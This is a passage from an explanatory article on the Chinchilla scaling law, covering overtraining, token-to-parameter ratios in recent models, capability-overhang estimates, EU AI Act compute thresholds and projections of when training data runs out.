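| DeepMind, rounded | 0.088 | 0.083 | 1.941 | 1.937 |
| DeepMind, unrounded | 0.078 | 0.085 | 1.914 | 1.921 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 0.057 | 0.081 | 1.949 | 1.974 |

The claim holds only with the rounded constants. A model of about 120 trillion parameters would match Chinchilla with DeepMind's unrounded constants, and about 2.2 trillion would be enough with the refit.

The practical advice still holds, though. Training 2.2 trillion parameters on 300 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's predicted loss would take about 6.7 times Chinchilla's compute, so adding text took far less compute than adding parameters alone. The formula is poor evidence that such a model would perform as predicted, because it would have only 0.14 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's five outliers, the runs that the formula fit worst, were the ones with fewer than 0.4. The refit also reduces Chinchilla's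 predicted advantage in loss over Gopher to 0.026, from 0.057 with the rounded constants.

### Why developers overtrain

DeepMind's optimum minimises the compute used to train a model and does not account for the compute used to run it. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes, compared with about 6 for each training token. Once users have put three times as many tokens through a model as it was trained on, running it has used about as much compute as training it.

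Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this to the calculation. They fixed the loss that a developer wants and looked for the model size N and training tokens D that minimise

6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects users to put 2 trillion tokens through it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer gives the same loss and saves 17% of the total compute. Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's original constants. With Epoch AI's, the saving is larger, about 28%:

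| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 260 billion | 577 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 82 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.0 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²² |
| Compute in use (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total (FLOP) | 7.2 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² |

The smaller model takes about 20% more compute to train, which the developer recovers after about 330 billion tokens of use. The compute-optimal model is still the right choice if little use is expected, but the best model is much smaller if heavy use is expected. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens of use, Sardana and colleagues recommend training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, which cuts total compute by 28%.

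By the refitted formula, a model smaller than about 15% of the compute-optimal size will never reach the target loss, however long it trains, because more text reduces only the data term. Most of DeepMind's data came from runs with fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, so it was unclear whether heavily overtrained models would keep improving. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, although only the smallest went beyond 1,000. All of them kept improving, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios would predict, so calculations like the one above probably underestimate somewhat the compute that overtraining requires.

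Meta's models show the change in practice. Llama 2 70B had 2 trillion training tokens in 2023, and Llama 3 70B had 15 trillion in 2024. Meta used several times more compute and added no parameters. By the 20-to-1 rule, the later model's compute would have suited about 230 billion parameters. The refitted formula puts the cost of staying at 70 billion at only about 0.01 in loss, in return for a model that takes less than a third of the compute to run. (Cheap running matters to people worried about AI risk as well, because it means more copies.)

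Closed models seem to have shrunk too. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated from speed and price that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. The GPT-4o estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Erdil attributed the shrinking partly to DeepMind's finding and partly to the surge in demand after ChatGPT. He did not expect it to continue, since developers could switch from OpenAI's scaling law to DeepMind's only once.

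### The ratios developers use now

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which makes the ratio of training tokens to parameters harder to define. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that a layer in such a model contains many small networks, and a gating function sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion on each token. A developer can count all the parameters or only the active ones, and the resulting ratios can differ by a factor of 30.

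Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*. Those for Qwen3 and GLM-5 come from an online table, *synthetic pretraining tracker*. For the V4 models, the parameter counts come from DeepSeek and the token counts come from The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training tokens | Per parameter | Per active parameter |
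|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | 2023 | 2 trillion | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 trillion | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 484 |
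| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 713 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 2026 | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |

Small models are trained on much more data per parameter. Alibaba trained all its Qwen3 models on the same 36 trillion tokens, so the one with 0.6 billion parameters had 60,000 tokens per parameter. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the ratio of training data to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models whose parameters anyone can download. Recent ones had about 20 times DeepMind's compute-optimal ratio.

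Czech and colleagues argue that the largest model in a family is still often close to compute-optimal. Llama 3.1 405B fits this well, since it was trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than the 70-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of 21 tokens per total parameter is also close to Chinchilla's 20, but probably by coincidence. DeepMind fitted its formula to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so we can't tell from it whether to compare 20 with that ratio or with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 673 tokens per active parameter.

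### What the formula leaves out

Researchers have tried to address some of these gaps by extending DeepMind's formula. Czech and colleagues list extensions for mixture-of-experts models, repeated text, data quality and low-precision arithmetic, among others. Developers now use the formula as a starting point and refit it to their own models.

Other changes are harder to add as an extra term. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one, so it learns more from each token than it would from ordinary text. Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for V4 and used distillation to combine their skills in one model. The 6ND rule doesn't count the compute used for the teacher models or for generating synthetic training text.

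Developers also spend compute when a model answers, by letting it write out long reasoning or try a problem many times. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied repeated attempts in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. If the smaller model succeeds 20% of the time, ten tries give it an 89% chance of solving the problem at least once.

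Roberts and colleagues fitted this trade-off to 106 models and found that the best choice was much smaller and more heavily overtrained than DeepMind's rule suggests. They then trained such models, which beat the compute-optimal ones when both used the same amount of compute to run, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning. But all their models had fewer than a billion parameters and were tested on simple tasks. Their measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, whereas in real use someone still has to pick out the right answer.

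Reinforcement learning is the largest addition to training since 2022. A model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining. It then attempts problems, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* examines how a developer should divide compute between the two stages, using small models that learned chess from human games and then practised on puzzles. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining also improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. If it holds for much larger models, the pretraining loss that DeepMind's formula predicts will remain useful, but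 the formula will apply to a shrinking share of the compute budget.

It is hard to say how large that part is now, because developers rarely publish a breakdown. The best public one is for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the processor hours used at each stage. For the final version of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the stage that included reinforcement learning took only about 8% of the hours, and nearly all the rest went into the base model. Leading companies may well use a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning.

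But final runs took only a small share of the processor time for Olmo 3, while experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82%. Morrison and colleagues report that development took 68.5% of the pretraining time, which implies that pretraining took between 40% and 50% of the total. They also cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs use only 10 to 23% of research and development compute at three major AI companies. Researchers also use scaling laws during development, to compare designs and datasets on small models before committing to a large run.

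## Did it reveal a capability overhang?

Chinchilla gave people who worried about capability overhangs a real example, because DeepMind got more out of existing hardware once it knew a better method. Nardo (2022) concluded in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* that developers could improve their models "imminently", without waiting for larger budgets or new algorithms.

The worry is mostly that a better training method could improve capabilities with little warning. New hardware takes years to build, and outsiders can see at least some of it coming, but a better method can spread as fast as people read a paper. If all the leading developers had been misallocating their compute, they could correct the mistake within months, and a forecaster who watched only chip sales would miss the change.

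A developer can use the correction to get:

- a more capable model for the same training compute
- an equally capable model for less training compute
- a smaller model, which costs less to run and can therefore run in more copies

It has to trade the first two benefits against each other, but the model comes out smaller either way.

### More capability for the same compute

Scores on the MMLU exam questions give a rough idea of the size of the jump. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023, a gain of 6.3 points in a year. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points. By that measure, DeepMind got more than a year's expected progress out of the same compute. But the forecasters had been too cautious, since Gopher had already passed their figure for June 2022.

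Another comparison uses perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. On WikiText-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Gopher's perplexity was 7.75 and Chinchilla's was 7.16, about 8% lower. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to results from about 230 language models on this and two similar tests. They estimated that a year of better training methods lowers perplexity by around 10%, so Chinchilla's improvement would equal about nine months of progress. This is probably a slight overestimate, since Chinchilla was more likely than Gopher to have seen the test articles during training.

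### The same capability for less compute

Researchers usually express such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. DeepMind's formula makes this easy to calculate. Along the compute-optimal path, the avoidable part of the loss falls as a power of compute, so one can work backwards from a loss to the smallest budget that reaches it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the result for DeepMind's rounded constants:

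C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

Under Chinchilla's loss formula, GPT-3 has a predicted loss of 2.002. A compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss would need about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used. It would have 15 billion parameters and train on 1.2 trillion tokens.

Nardo made a similar calculation for Google's PaLM and concluded that about three quarters of its training budget was wasted. On an estimated cost of $12 million, that would be $9 million. But Nardo entered 585 billion training tokens. Ho and colleagues give PaLM 1.44 tokens per parameter, which makes about 780 billion. With this figure and the same constants:

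- PaLM's training compute was 6 × (5.4 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹¹), or 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.042 + 0.192, or 1.924.
- The smallest budget that reaches this loss is about 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP, for a model with 35 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens.

The saving is about 72%, so correcting the token count hardly changes Nardo's answer. The constants matter much more. These estimates rely on the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues found to be poorly fitted, and repeating the calculations with Epoch AI's refit roughly halves the gains:

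| | GPT-3 | Gopher | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.2 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Gain, DeepMind's rounded constants | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Gain, Epoch AI's refit | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Size of equivalent model, rounded constants | 15 billion | 16 billion | 35 billion |
| Size of equivalent model, refit | 41 billion | 47 billion | 116 billion |

With the refit, Google could have saved about 42% of PaLM's compute, or $5 million of its $12 million cost. The saving is smaller than with the rounded constants because the refit gives a much lower penalty for training on too little text. For GPT-3, that penalty (the data term in the loss formula) falls from 0.25 to 0.13.

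A factor of about two is probably the better estimate, since the refit matches DeepMind's own data more closely. The factor can be this low even for models with less than a tenth of the recommended tokens per parameter, because the loss changes slowly near the optimum.

### Did the gain grow with scale?

OpenAI's exponents differ from DeepMind's, so the two recipes diverge further as budgets grow. Ho and colleagues compared the lowest loss each law predicts for a given budget. They put the gain from switching at 1.75-fold for models on the scale of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and 4-fold for models on the scale of PaLM. The comparison is imperfect because the two laboratories fitted their laws to different text.

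Gundlach and colleagues instead treated DeepMind's formula as the truth and calculated what would happen to a developer who followed OpenAI's exponents exactly. Their formula gives these gains:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to DeepMind's recipe |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

This helps explain why the mistake lasted two years. The largest runs in OpenAI's 2020 experiments used at most about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that scale the two recipes are almost equally good, with a gain of about 1.3, so those experiments could hardly have exposed the error. Gundlach and colleagues argue more generally that an improvement whose benefit grows with scale is hard to recognise before someone has used a lot of compute on it.

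The larger gains in the table are mostly hypothetical, though. For PaLM's budget, OpenAI's exponents imply a model with about 2.3 trillion parameters trained on only 180 billion tokens, which would have required 26 times the optimal compute. Google built a model less than a quarter of that size and trained it on over four times as much text. By this calculation, both GPT-3 and PaLM were much better balanced than OpenAI's recommendation, although Ho and colleagues describe them as close to it.

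Nardo found the same in a dataset of 45 language models from 2018 to 2022. Training text grew about 2.3-fold a year. For the same compute, OpenAI's scaling law would have implied 1.7-fold growth and DeepMind's 2.8-fold. Developers had thus avoided much of the theoretical waste without knowing it. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe behind many historical models is unclear and that their estimate is not causal evidence.

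The mistake's effect grows with scale, which still matters for the overhang argument. If developers had kept multiplying their budgets and using OpenAI's exponents for another few years, the eventual correction would have produced a much larger jump in capability.

### Cheaper models and more copies

Chinchilla's result reduced the compute needed to run a model of a given capability more than the compute needed to train it. With the refitted constants, a compute-optimal model that matched GPT-3, Gopher or PaLM would be four to six times smaller and use that much less compute per token. With DeepMind's rounded constants, the reduction would be 12- to 17-fold. At two bytes per parameter, the refit lowers the memory needed to hold a GPT-3 equivalent from 350 gigabytes to 82, so people with far less hardware could run it.

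This also affects how many copies a developer can run as soon as training ends. Suppose a cluster of machines trains a model in T seconds. It performs 6 × N × D operations in that time, and generating one token takes about 2 × N. If the developer then switches the whole cluster from training to running the model, it can produce

(6 × N × D / T) / (2 × N) = 3 × D / T tokens per second

The number of tokens a training cluster could generate per second depends only on the amount of training text and the length of the training run, because the model's size cancels out. A cluster that could train Gopher in 100 days would generate about 104,000 tokens per second with Gopher. A slightly larger cluster that could train Chinchilla in the same time would generate about 486,000 with Chinchilla. At 50 tokens per second for each copy, that is about 2,100 copies of Gopher or 9,700 of Chinchilla. Real systems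 would run fewer copies, because generating text uses hardware less efficiently than training does.

The gap widens for future models. If compute grows a thousandfold and the length of training stays the same, OpenAI's recipe implies 6.5 times as many tokens per second from the training cluster, while DeepMind's implies about 32 times as many. DeepMind's law therefore means that whoever trains a very capable model will be able to run a larger number of them. (Each copy isn't necessarily faster. Chinchilla is half as wide as Gopher but has the same 80 layers, and a token has to pass through the layers one after another.)

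Lukas Finnveden, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worked through what this could mean in *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized*. Finnveden assumed that the world would devote about a quarter of its AI chips at the time, or 10²¹ FLOP per second, to running human-level AI. A compute-optimal model that took a year to train on that hardware could then produce around 23 million tokens per second, or roughly 500,000 simultaneous streams at 50 tokens per second. (The simple formula above gives 31 million tokens, which is close enough for an estimate of this kind.)

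Finnveden drew a partly reassuring conclusion from the prospect of half a million AI workers arriving at once. With so many tokens available, AI systems could contribute more to AI research than humans do while each token was still worth less than a second of a human researcher's thought. The first systems to automate research might then work through huge numbers of small, mediocre steps, which people could check. Finnveden later accepted that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, probably undermined part of this hope. The estimate assumes that models continue to need a lot of training text. If they learned much more from each token, D would fall and so would the number of copies.

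### How it compares with other progress

Ho and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a twofold gain equals eight months of progress and a fourfold gain about 16. Either would be a large gain for one paper, but hardly a break with the trend. Over the whole period, better methods reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of about 22,000, while developers increased their physical compute about a millionfold. The transformer, the network design behind all the models discussed here, accounted for about a sevenfold gain by itself.

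Gundlach and colleagues reached a smaller total by a different route. They trained small models with older and newer methods, measured the differences and extrapolated to a typical notable model of 2023, which they put at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They compared everything with the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer scaled by OpenAI's law | 352 |
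| From OpenAI's law to DeepMind's | 3.7 |
| Other improvements | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The switch to DeepMind's law makes up about 16% of the total, counted in doublings, which makes it the second-largest improvement identified, far behind the transformer. The figure of 3.7 uses DeepMind's rounded constants, and the refit would lower it to about 2.4.

The total is much less certain than the share. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and changing the measured gap between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25% moves the total anywhere from 485 to almost 36,000. The choice of baseline also matters a lot. The same series of ever-larger modern models appears to become 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but shows no yearly growth in efficiency when measured against an ordinary transformer, because most of the growing advantage comes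 from scale and not from new ideas. It is therefore hard to say how many months of "normal" progress Chinchilla represents.

Training compute was growing quickly at the same time. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) puts the increase at about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and about 70-fold again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, a twofold gain is about a sixth of one of those increases, and a fourfold gain is about a third.

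Running costs have fallen even faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of tokens falls between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites research finding that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold a year on a harder set. These figures include the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, so they don't isolate the effect of better methods. But even the slowest of these declines would match a four- to sixfold saving in well under two years.

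### Why developers couldn't use it at once

Nardo's word "imminently" skips some steps. DeepMind couldn't turn Gopher into Chinchilla. It had to train a new model from scratch. Other developers also had to find the compute for a new run, wait weeks or months for it to finish, and collect and clean more data. By the refit, a GPT-3 equivalent needs about 780 billion tokens, nearly twice what OpenAI's filtered web crawl held. (Whether enough text existed for much larger models is a separate question.)

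The savings on training were of little use to developers that already had a large model. OpenAI had paid to train GPT-3 in 2020, and using another 60% of that compute to train an equally good model would have made sense only if lower running costs made up for the expense. Newcomers without such a model stood to gain more.

The gain was also available only once. Some people still took the discovery as a sign that there were more such mistakes to find. Matt Goldenberg, commenting under Nardo's post, pointed out that the finding showed large improvements were available, but also meant that one fewer remained. Which consideration weighs more depends on how many people thought there were to begin with.

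Chinchilla gives only weak support to the more extreme overhang scenario, in which a new method suddenly multiplies what the world's computers can do. Forethought argues that a much better learning method must be possible, because humans become generally intelligent without reading an internet's worth of text, and that someone who found one could apply it to data centres already built for the current, inefficient methods. But such a method would have to make performance improve much faster with compute. DeepMind found a better balance of model size and training data within the existing method, and the improvement was closer to twofold than to a thousandfold.

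### Rules based on training compute

Even a twofold gain matters for laws that use a fixed training-compute threshold to decide which models need extra oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a "systemic risk", if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents.

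A developer that used 10²⁵ FLOP with PaLM's ratio of tokens to parameters would train a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to the refitted formula, or 2.6 × 10²⁴ according to DeepMind's rounded constants. Under either estimate, it would be just as capable but fall below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

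Ordinary progress in methods has the same effect and soon adds up to a larger one. Forethought uses Epoch AI's estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, and models just below the fixed threshold would become steadily more capable. Overtraining has the opposite effect because it uses more compute than the model's capability strictly requires.

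The Act partly allows for this. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model comparably capable, and it can change the threshold as algorithms improve. But officials must notice the improvement to do either, and a developer may keep a better training method secret.

Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed threshold might remain effective for longer than the headline rates of progress imply. If most of the gains appear only at large scale, developers who stay well below the threshold benefit less from new methods. Gundlach and colleagues also argue that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow how quickly methods improve, because researchers need large training runs to learn which ideas work at scale.

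## Did it mean that training data would run out?

DeepMind's recipe required far more text than anyone was using. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters would need 216.2 trillion. The amount of text needed would also grow much faster with compute than under OpenAI's recipe.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Under Chinchilla's result, fourfold compute calls for twice the text, so demand for text would double every year, much faster than supply. The problem is worse outside English. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, point out that a model the size of MT-NLG would need 11 trillion tokens, or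 over 30 terabytes of text, and that most languages have several orders of magnitude less.

### The first estimates

In July 2022 nostalgebraist's post *chinchilla's wild implications* made this worry popular. It reviewed the sources that developers had described, including filtered web pages and specialised collections such as code and scientific papers. nostalgebraist found the published papers too vague to settle how much text was left, but roughly estimated the total at 3.2 trillion tokens. Google's PaLM paper had already hinted at scarcity, noting that some of its data began to repeat at around 780 billion tokens.

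At 20 tokens per parameter, 3.2 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 160 billion parameters. Training it would take about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only a fifth more than Google had used for PaLM. If the total of 3.2 trillion was right, developers could not scale compute-optimal models much further before running out of data.

Nardo worked out when a cap of that size would bind. With T as the number of years since the start of 2018, the amount of training text D followed one of two trends:

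- log₁₀ D = 0.356T + 9.88, if developers carried on as before
- log₁₀ D = 0.450T + 9.81, if they switched to DeepMind's recipe

The first trend reaches 3.2 trillion tokens in May 2025 and the second in December 2023. Nardo assumed that all further growth in compute would then go into parameters.

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI took up nostalgebraist's argument in *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022) and made their own estimates of supply and demand. They expected developers to use up high-quality text in 2024 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They warned that these dates depended on there being no major innovations in data efficiency, an assumption they called unrealistic.

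### What happened instead

Developers exceeded the supposed limit. Google's PaLM 2, released in 2023, probably used about 4 trillion tokens. In 2024, Databricks reported 12 trillion for its DBRX model and Meta reported 15 trillion for Llama 3. Even without a cap, Nardo's faster trend would have put a model released in April 2024 at only 4.4 trillion, though the trend describes typical models, so the largest ones should lie above it. Overtraining explains much of the difference, since Nardo had assumed that developers would stop at the compute-optimal amount.

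Alibaba then used 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025, more than eleven times nostalgebraist's total. Growth in published token counts seems to have stalled since. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 33 trillion in 2026, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion for a model from the American company Arcee. This could be a sign that data is scarce, but developers have also moved compute to reinforcement learning, and several leading companies don't publish their counts.

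A token count also includes repeated passes over the same text, as well as text that other models generated, so it doesn't measure how much human writing a developer has found.

### Why the early totals were too low

Epoch AI's researchers revised their estimate in June 2024. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, started from the size of Google's search index:

- The index holds about 250 billion web pages.
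- An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text.
- A token takes up about 4 bytes.

Multiplying these gives about 440 trillion tokens. When they allowed for the uncertainty in each number, their median was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of quality. They then multiplied this usable text by up to five, because developers can train on the same text several times. Epoch AI summarises the result as an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

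In 2022, the team assumed that good training data was about half web text and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, which gave an estimate of only about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers later showed that carefully filtered web text could do better than curated collections. This raised the estimate about fivefold, and counting repeated passes over the same data multiplied it by another two to five. nostalgebraist's lower total was mostly a tally of what developers had already collected, so it was weak evidence of how much more they could find.

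Villalobos and colleagues estimated demand for training data by averaging two projections. One continued the historical growth of datasets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other started from expected compute budgets and applied the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, so a training run of C FLOP would use √(20C/6) tokens. They estimated that developers would most likely use up the stock of text in 2028, in a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

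| Estimate | Usable text | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| nostalgebraist's total, with Nardo's dates | 3.2 trillion tokens | December 2023 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | about 10 trillion | 2024 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | about 300 trillion, counting repeats | 2028 (80% interval 2026 to 2032) |

Overtraining uses up the data sooner. At five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the stock would last until 2027, and at a hundred times, only until 2025. That year has passed, and the largest published training token count is still about an eighth of the stock. Developers train small models at such extreme ratios, but not the models that use the most compute.

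The limit is much closer if we count only Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most open datasets come from. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it holds 130 trillion tokens. If 10% to 40% of those are good enough to use, that leaves 13 to 52 trillion, and Alibaba's 36 trillion is already in that range. So developers have probably used most of the text that was easy to get, though they haven't run out.

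Developers could also use other sources of data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would gravely violate people's privacy. Hiring writers would be slow and expensive, since ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Images and video may help more. In a separate analysis that counts them along with repeated training passes over the same data, Epoch AI expects the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens to be available by 2030.

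### Training on the same text again

Before 2023, most developers of large language models made only one pass over their data. Muennighoff and colleagues tested whether more passes would help by training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size made a single pass over 178 billion. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

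They extended DeepMind's formula by replacing the number of tokens with an "effective" number, in which repeated tokens gradually lose value. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first, then

effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 8 | 6.6 times |
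| 16 | 10.5 times |
| no limit | 16 times |

Muennighoff and colleagues also replaced part of the text with computer code. Models trained on half code and half English did as well on language tasks as models trained on English alone. The researchers therefore suggested that a developer could double a dataset by adding code and then train on it four times, which would give eight times as many training tokens as one pass over the original dataset.

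The formula implies that extra passes over the same text never raise the loss, but when Muennighoff and colleagues made 44 passes, the loss started rising partway through training. This is overfitting, in which the model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting to DeepMind's formula. In its simplest version, the penalty is a constant times R × N/U, where R is the number of extra passes, N is the size of the model and U is the amount of unique text.

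They then tested the competing formulas by training the model that each one favours. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the results were:

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, treating repeated text as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues' | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues' | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

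This contradicts the advice of Muennighoff and colleagues, who had favoured smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a choice the earlier team made when analysing its runs.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, explain why studies of repetition had seemed to conflict. If the dataset stays the same size, larger models tolerate fewer passes: the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. If the dataset grows with the model, the best number hardly changes. They also measured the value of repeated text directly. On a second pass, a token was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after

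2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes

This comes to about five passes over the data at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. So overtrained models, which now include most small ones, can make more use of repeated text.

With half a billion unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss came at 5.3 passes. Since the repeated tokens were worth about half as much as fresh ones, this is like having about three times as much text, near the low end of what Epoch AI had allowed for. All of these experiments used much smaller models than commercial ones. Repeating one chunk several times before moving to the next was far worse than going through the whole dataset repeatedly.

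### Spending more compute on a fixed dataset

A developer with no new text can still build a bigger model. Epoch AI calculated from DeepMind's formula that this would give at most the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. The formula in fact gives a ceiling of about 50-fold for any amount of text, since extra parameters can't reduce the data term. (Epoch AI's refit of the constants gives about 56-fold.)

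DeepMind's formula may understate how much a shortage of text hurts large models. It implies that a shortage raises loss by the same amount whatever the model's size, but Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that it raises loss more for large models.

Better training methods can get more out of limited data. Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. With the best values, which were about 30 times the usual one for the largest models, every increase in size lowered the loss. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered it further.

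Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the combination, even with unlimited compute. Running several models takes more compute than running one, but they distilled eight models into one that kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

Heavier weight decay also largely closed a gap between ordinary language models and diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) had reported that diffusion models do better when data is limited. Xu and colleagues reproduced that advantage at the usual weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 for diffusion models against 3.88 for ordinary ones. With strong weight decay the two were about level, at 3.48 and 3.42. Hiding some of the input still helped ordinary models a little, about as much as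 having 1.3 times the unique text.

These gains are large, but they were measured with 200 million tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 75,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues' fits predict that the advantage will persist with more text, but nobody has shown this at close to full scale.

### Text and practice that models generate

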